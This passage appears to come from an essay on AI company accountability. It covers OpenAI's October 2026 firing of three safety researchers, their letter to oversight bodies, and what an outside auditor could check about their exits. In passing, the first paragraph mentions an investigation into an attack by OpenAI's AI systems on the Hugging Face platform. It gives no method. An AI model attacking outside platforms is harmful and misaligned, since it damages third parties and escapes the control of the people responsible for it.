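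That still doesn't explain why someone had to leave, which may be the question people care about most. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for METR during an investigation into an attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told OpenAI's oversight bodies that the firings had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". Koch (2026), who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the case shows the danger of self-policing.

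To judge whether those dismissals were fair, an auditor would need the researchers' messages, their managers' notes and probably legal advice, the records a company has the best reasons to protect. An employment tribunal or court is better equipped to make that judgment. But an auditor could find out how long the three had to sign any exit papers, what OpenAI told them about their equity and whether they may discuss it, using dates, standard emails and the researchers' own copies.
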